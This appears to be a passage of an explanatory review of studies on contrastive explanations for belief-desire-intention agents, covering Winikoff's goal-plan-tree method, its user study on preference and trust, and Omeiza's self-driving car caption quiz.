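The trees in the maze experiment showed Bob's actions but no reasons for them. Winikoff's coffee agent can give reasons because a programmer wrote down its goals, its plans and the conditions for choosing among them. When a question named a foil, the agent cut its answer from six reasons to two. Winikoff used such agents to measure how much a foil shortens an answer, and whether people prefer the shorter answer or trust the agent more after reading it.

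### The tree behind the coffee agent

A *goal-plan tree* shows how the goals of a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent break down into smaller goals and actions. The coffee agent has this tree:

- Get coffee, by choosing one of:
  - Kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available:
    1. Get a card, either its own (if it has one) or a colleague's (if one is available)
    2. Go to the kitchen
    3. Get the coffee
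  - Office coffee, if Ann is in: go to her office, get a pod, get the coffee
  - Shop coffee, if it has money: go to the shop, pay, get the coffee

In the example, Ann is out, but the agent has money and could use either card. It fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen.

In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff had already proposed that agents explain themselves through beliefs, desires and *valuings*, which are preferences for one option over another. To explain an action, the program works up the tree from that action, collecting the goals above it and the conditions that made it possible. At each choice, it also collects the reasons the agent didn't take another branch. If a branch was unavailable, the reason is a belief, such as that Ann was out; otherwise, it is a valuing.

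For some choices, the agent checks options in a fixed order and takes the first one whose condition holds. The answer then includes only the earlier options that failed. It gives no valuing for that choice because the order determines which option the agent takes.

### Which reasons the foil removes

Suppose the user asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's. The two actions part at the choice of card, so the program drops almost everything that comes from higher up the tree:

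| Reason in the full answer | Kept? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| It wanted kitchen coffee | No | Either card serves this goal |
| A staff card was available | No | This is a condition for kitchen coffee, whichever card it uses |
| Ann was out | No | This belongs to the choice of coffee |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | No | This also belongs to the choice of coffee |
| It had its own card | Yes | This made the action possible |
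| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Yes | This settled the choice of card |

The program also drops the preconditions of earlier actions. Winikoff assumes that people ask about the first action that surprised them, so they have no questions about what came before it.

The contrastive answer is no shorter than the full one if the foil lies on a different branch. Suppose the user asks why the agent fetched its card instead of going to the shop. These two actions diverge at the top of the tree, so under Winikoff's rules all six reasons stay in the answer. Two of them don't help, because Ann would have been out whether the agent went to the kitchen or the shop, and whose card it used has nothing to do with why it didn't go to the shop. The filter removes reasons above the point where fact and foil diverge, but it doesn't check whether each remaining reason is relevant to the foil.

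### When the user names no foil

If the user only asks "why did you do that?", the program finds every *valid foil*. Winikoff defines valid foils by their position in the tree. The fact and the foil must lie on different branches of the same choice, and each must be a possible first action on its branch. If the fact is fetching its own card, the valid foils are fetching a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. Going to Ann's office is a valid foil even though she is out, which is sensible because the user may not know that.

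The program then works out the answer for each foil and takes their union, so it keeps any reason that appears in at least one answer:

E(X / ?) = ⋃ E(X / f), over every valid foil f

A vaguer question therefore gets an answer at least as long as the one for any single foil. In the coffee example, the shop alone is enough to bring in all six reasons, so asking the plain question doesn't shorten the answer.

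The definition also gives an empty answer when there is no valid foil. This happens with going to the kitchen, which is never the first action on its branch because the agent has to get a card first. The definition assumes that anyone surprised by the agent choosing kitchen coffee would have asked when it fetched its card, but a person may notice the agent only when it walks into the kitchen. A working system would need to fall back on the full answer in that case.

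Davies and Esfandiari's *Ex-Plan* avoids the union by requiring the user to name a foil. If several plans contain the foil action, the program picks the one whose conditions are most like those of the plan the agent followed. It then looks for conditions that only the foil plan needed, and searches the agent's log for the last event that made each one false. In their example, a household robot orders beer online, and the user asks why it didn't get one from the fridge. The answer points to the moment the robot found the fridge empty.

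This shows the user when the alternative became impossible, which Winikoff's answers don't. But it works only if something blocked the alternative. The coffee agent could have used a colleague's card, so a search for a failed condition would find nothing. Winikoff's method can at least report a preference in that case.

### A thousand random trees

A contrastive answer can't be longer than the full one, because it contains only reasons from the full answer. To find out how much shorter it usually is, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes and up to five levels. The trees' dimensions followed an earlier tree for a pancake-making robot. For every action in every tree, the program compared the full answer with the contrastive answer for each valid foil.

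When full answers had more than ten factors, the median length of contrastive answers stayed roughly flat, so the gap between the two widened as full answers got longer. Contrastive answers were also much shorter than full answers in two existing trees, one for an elevator controller and one for a logistics task.

The random trees may exaggerate the saving, because the contrastive answer removes reasons that a better full answer wouldn't have included. A full answer includes the preconditions of all the earlier actions, except those that the agent brought about itself. For example, getting coffee requires being at the shop, but the answer omits this precondition because the agent has just walked there. In the published code, the random actions have preconditions but no effects, so this exception never applies. A full answer about the tenth action therefore contains at least ten preconditions,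 and the contrastive answer drops nine of them.

The test also covered only questions that named a foil. People often leave the foil out, and the test doesn't show how long the answers are when the program then has to take the union.

### Six scenarios, two robots

Winikoff then tested the answers on people recruited through the Prolific website. Of 161 responses, 30 failed at least one attention check and another 27 gave inconsistent ratings of trust, which left 104. The published averages imply that 35 of these people saw full answers, 34 contrastive answers and 35 no explanation.

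Everyone read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. Software selected the reasons, and Winikoff turned them into English by hand. At the end, all 104 participants saw both answers to each scenario side by side and chose between them on a five-point scale:

| Action | Reasons in full answer | Contrastive answer | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot takes ingredients from the cupboard | 5 | The ingredients are at home | Contrastive (p = 0.002) |
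| 2. Robot mixes by hand | 3 | It has no mixer | Contrastive (p = 0.0001) |
| 3. Robot flips a pancake with a spatula | 4 | It has a spatula | Full (p = 0.004) |
| 4. Drone moves towards a charging station | 4 | It was not at the station | Full (p = 0.000009) |
| 5. Drone hands over supplies | 7 | It was with the responder, held the supplies and had not delivered them | Not significant (p = 0.29) |
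| 6. Drone moves towards the depot | 7 | It had no supplies and was not at the depot | Not significant (p = 0.81) |

In the sixth scenario, responses clustered at both ends of the scale, so the lack of an average preference hides a real disagreement.

The groups that saw only one kind of answer did not differ significantly in how they rated its quality or level of detail. People rated their own understanding higher with contrastive answers in the second scenario only (p = 0.041), and one such result among six tests could easily be due to chance.

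### Whether people had a different foil in mind

Winikoff suggests that people preferred the full answer when the contrastive one used a foil they hadn't thought of. In the third scenario, the foil was tossing the pancake instead of using the spatula. Someone who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake *now* would want to know that the first side was ready, but the filter had removed that reason.

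The same idea fits the fourth scenario, in which the drone had agreed to guide a rescuer but went to a charging station because its battery was low. Most people would probably ask why it didn't guide the rescuer. The contrastive answer instead explained why the drone moved towards the station rather than charging straight away, and it left out the low battery. Only the answers in the fourth and fifth scenarios named their foil, but naming a foil doesn't help if the user had a different one in mind.

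Length is another possible explanation, because the contrastive answers in the third and fourth scenarios gave only one reason, and Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, found evidence that such answers are too short. But the contrastive answers in the first two scenarios also gave only one reason, and people preferred them to the full answers, so a single reason may be enough when it is the right one.

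The foil explanation therefore seems plausible, but the study didn't test it. Nobody asked participants what they had expected, and each scenario came with only one foil. A direct test would keep the pancake scenario the same and vary the foil between tossing the pancake and waiting longer. If more people chose the contrastive answer when the foil matched the one they had named beforehand, that would be good evidence for this explanation. Winikoff recommends letting users specify the foil. This advice would also apply to COViz, which assumes that the user has the agent's second choice in mind.

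None of the answers in the six scenarios contained a valuing, although Winikoff and Sidorenko found that people were particularly likely to prefer explanations with one. So the results may not apply to answers like the coffee agent's, in which one of the two remaining reasons is a preference.

### Trust with and without an explanation

After the three scenarios about each system, participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. These are the median ratings:

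| System | No explanation | Contrastive answers | Full answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.33 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Search-and-rescue drone | 3.5 | 3.67 | 3.17 |

Another passage of the paper swaps the two medians for full answers, but the order of the groups stays the same either way.

Trust was significantly higher with contrastive answers than with full ones for both the robot (p = 0.009) and the drone (p = 0.042), but neither kind of answer differed significantly from no explanation. Winikoff writes in the discussion that full answers reduced trust compared with no explanation, which the test does not support. However, most of the gap in median trust between contrastive and full answers comes from full answers scoring below no explanation. The study therefore does not show that adding contrastive explanations to a robot makes people trust it more.

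Participants also said whether the system had done what it should. They were more positive with contrastive answers than with full ones in the first scenario (2.85 against 2.34, p = 0.005) and the second (2.85 against 2.51, p = 0.040). Winikoff doesn't explain the scoring, but presumably "yes" counted as 3, "unsure" as 2 and "no" as 1. If so, at least 12 of the 35 people who read the full answer in the first scenario didn't say that the robot was right to take the ingredients from the cupboard, compared with at most 5 of the 34 who read the contrastive answer.

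Perhaps the wording of the full answer put them off, since it would sound confused coming from a person talking about making pancakes. The answer was that the robot had not collected the ingredients, had not collected everything it needed, and wanted to collect everything it needed.

In the third and fourth scenarios, people who read full answers were less positive about the system's correctness than people who read no explanation (p = 0.010 and 0.012). Winikoff corrected these tests for comparing three groups but not for using six scenarios, and neither result would remain significant after that further correction. The effect, if real, is odd, because these are the two scenarios in which people preferred the full answer. Winikoff cites a similar result from Kaptein and colleagues, who found that explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations, and suspects that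 overly long or complicated answers reduce confidence.

### When higher trust is a good thing

Higher trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. Winikoff describes the systems in the study as trustworthy, and they acted sensibly in all six scenarios. Because no system made a mistake, the study can't show whether contrastive answers help people trust a good system or just make any system sound better. One way to find out would be to have the drone fly to a charging station when its battery is already full, and check whether the explanation lowers trust, as a useful one should.

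The materials seem to contain an accidental version of this test. In the last two scenarios, the drone had agreed to deliver supplies, but the full answers described its task as guiding the rescuer. The contrastive answers left the task out. Readers of the full answers therefore had a reason to doubt the drone just before they rated their trust in it, which may explain some of the difference between the groups.

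This was presumably a slip in the materials, but if a real drone had stored the wrong task, only the full answer would have revealed the fault. The contrastive answer leaves out what fact and foil have in common, which works well when the user is right to take that for granted. Someone checking an agent for faults can't, and may be better off with the longer answer even if it lowers their trust.

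### Full answers about single actions

A full answer in Winikoff's study is still a local explanation because it gives all the reasons for only one action, whereas the complete trees in the maze experiment gave an action for every situation. Someone who read the full answer about fetching the card would learn that Ann was out, but not what the agent would have done if she had been in. The goal-plan tree would be the closest thing to a global summary, but participants didn't see it. The study therefore can't show whether contrastive explanations are better than global summaries.

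The results also don't transfer easily to agents that learned their policies. Davies and Esfandiari point out that a BDI agent's alternatives are explicit, unlike those of an opaque learned policy. In *AgentSpeaX*, Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues also start from the idea that explicit beliefs, goals and plans let an explanation draw on what the agent actually executed. Winikoff suggests modelling a learned agent's observed behaviour as a graph and attributing beliefs and intentions to the agent. The reasons given would then be guesses based on behaviour and would carry the same risk of error as SySLLM's written summaries.

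Even an accurate valuing may explain little, because the program infers it from the choice. If the robot at the junction were a BDI agent that could freely choose either route, it would answer that it preferred the long one. The user would already know that, and the answer would not mention the trap. Winikoff notes that a designer can add each option's effects on the agent's values to the tree. The robot could then answer that the short route was less safe, but only because the designer had supplied that reason.

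### What passengers learned about a self-driving car

Winikoff's participants rated their own understanding. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, in *Towards Accountability*, had tested it with a quiz in 2021, and Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, gives the details. The study asked 101 people in the UK to imagine that they were passengers in a self-driving car. Each looked at 24 illustrated traffic scenarios with one of four kinds of caption:

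- "Why" captions gave the reason for the car's action.
- "Why not" captions gave the reason it didn't do something else, such as continue.
- "What if" captions described what would follow from an action.
- "What" captions described the action without a reason.

The cars drove on the right and some road signs were new, so UK participants couldn't rely only on what they already knew. They then answered 30 questions about scenarios without captions. Unlike the people in the maze experiment, they had to use what they had learned.

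| Caption | People | Average quiz score | Average rating of captions (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why not | 24 | 20.2 | 3.34 |
| Why | 27 | 17.8 | 3.83 |
| What | 26 | 16.1 | 2.83 |
| What if | 24 | 15.5 | 3.25 |

Omeiza concludes that "why not" captions led to the best understanding. They had the highest average quiz score, but overall they were significantly better only than "what" and "what if" captions. Of the three types of question in the quiz, the "why not" group had its clearest advantage over the "why" group on those asking which road user had broken a rule (p = 0.007). It also did better at predicting the car's next action (p = 0.04), but the "why" group did best at assessing what was going on in a scene.

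The captions differed in more than the foil. In near misses and collisions, the "why not" captions spelled out the relevant road rule, while the "why" captions only mentioned the offence. Stating the rule could have helped people identify who was at fault, especially when the rules were unfamiliar. But it probably doesn't fully explain the "why not" group's advantage, because that group also did better in scenarios with emergency vehicles (p < 0.001), where both kinds of caption gave a circumstance and a justification.

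These contrastive captions weren't designed to be short, so the study provides some evidence that a contrast can help people learn even when it doesn't shorten the explanation. However, people rated the "why" captions higher than the "why not" captions (p = 0.048), so ratings may not reflect how much an explanation helps people learn.

None of the captions significantly changed trust, which tended to fall after the scenarios. The drop may have been reasonable, as some scenarios showed the car in a collision. Quiz scores had almost no correlation (0.04) with changes in people's trust in self-driving cars.
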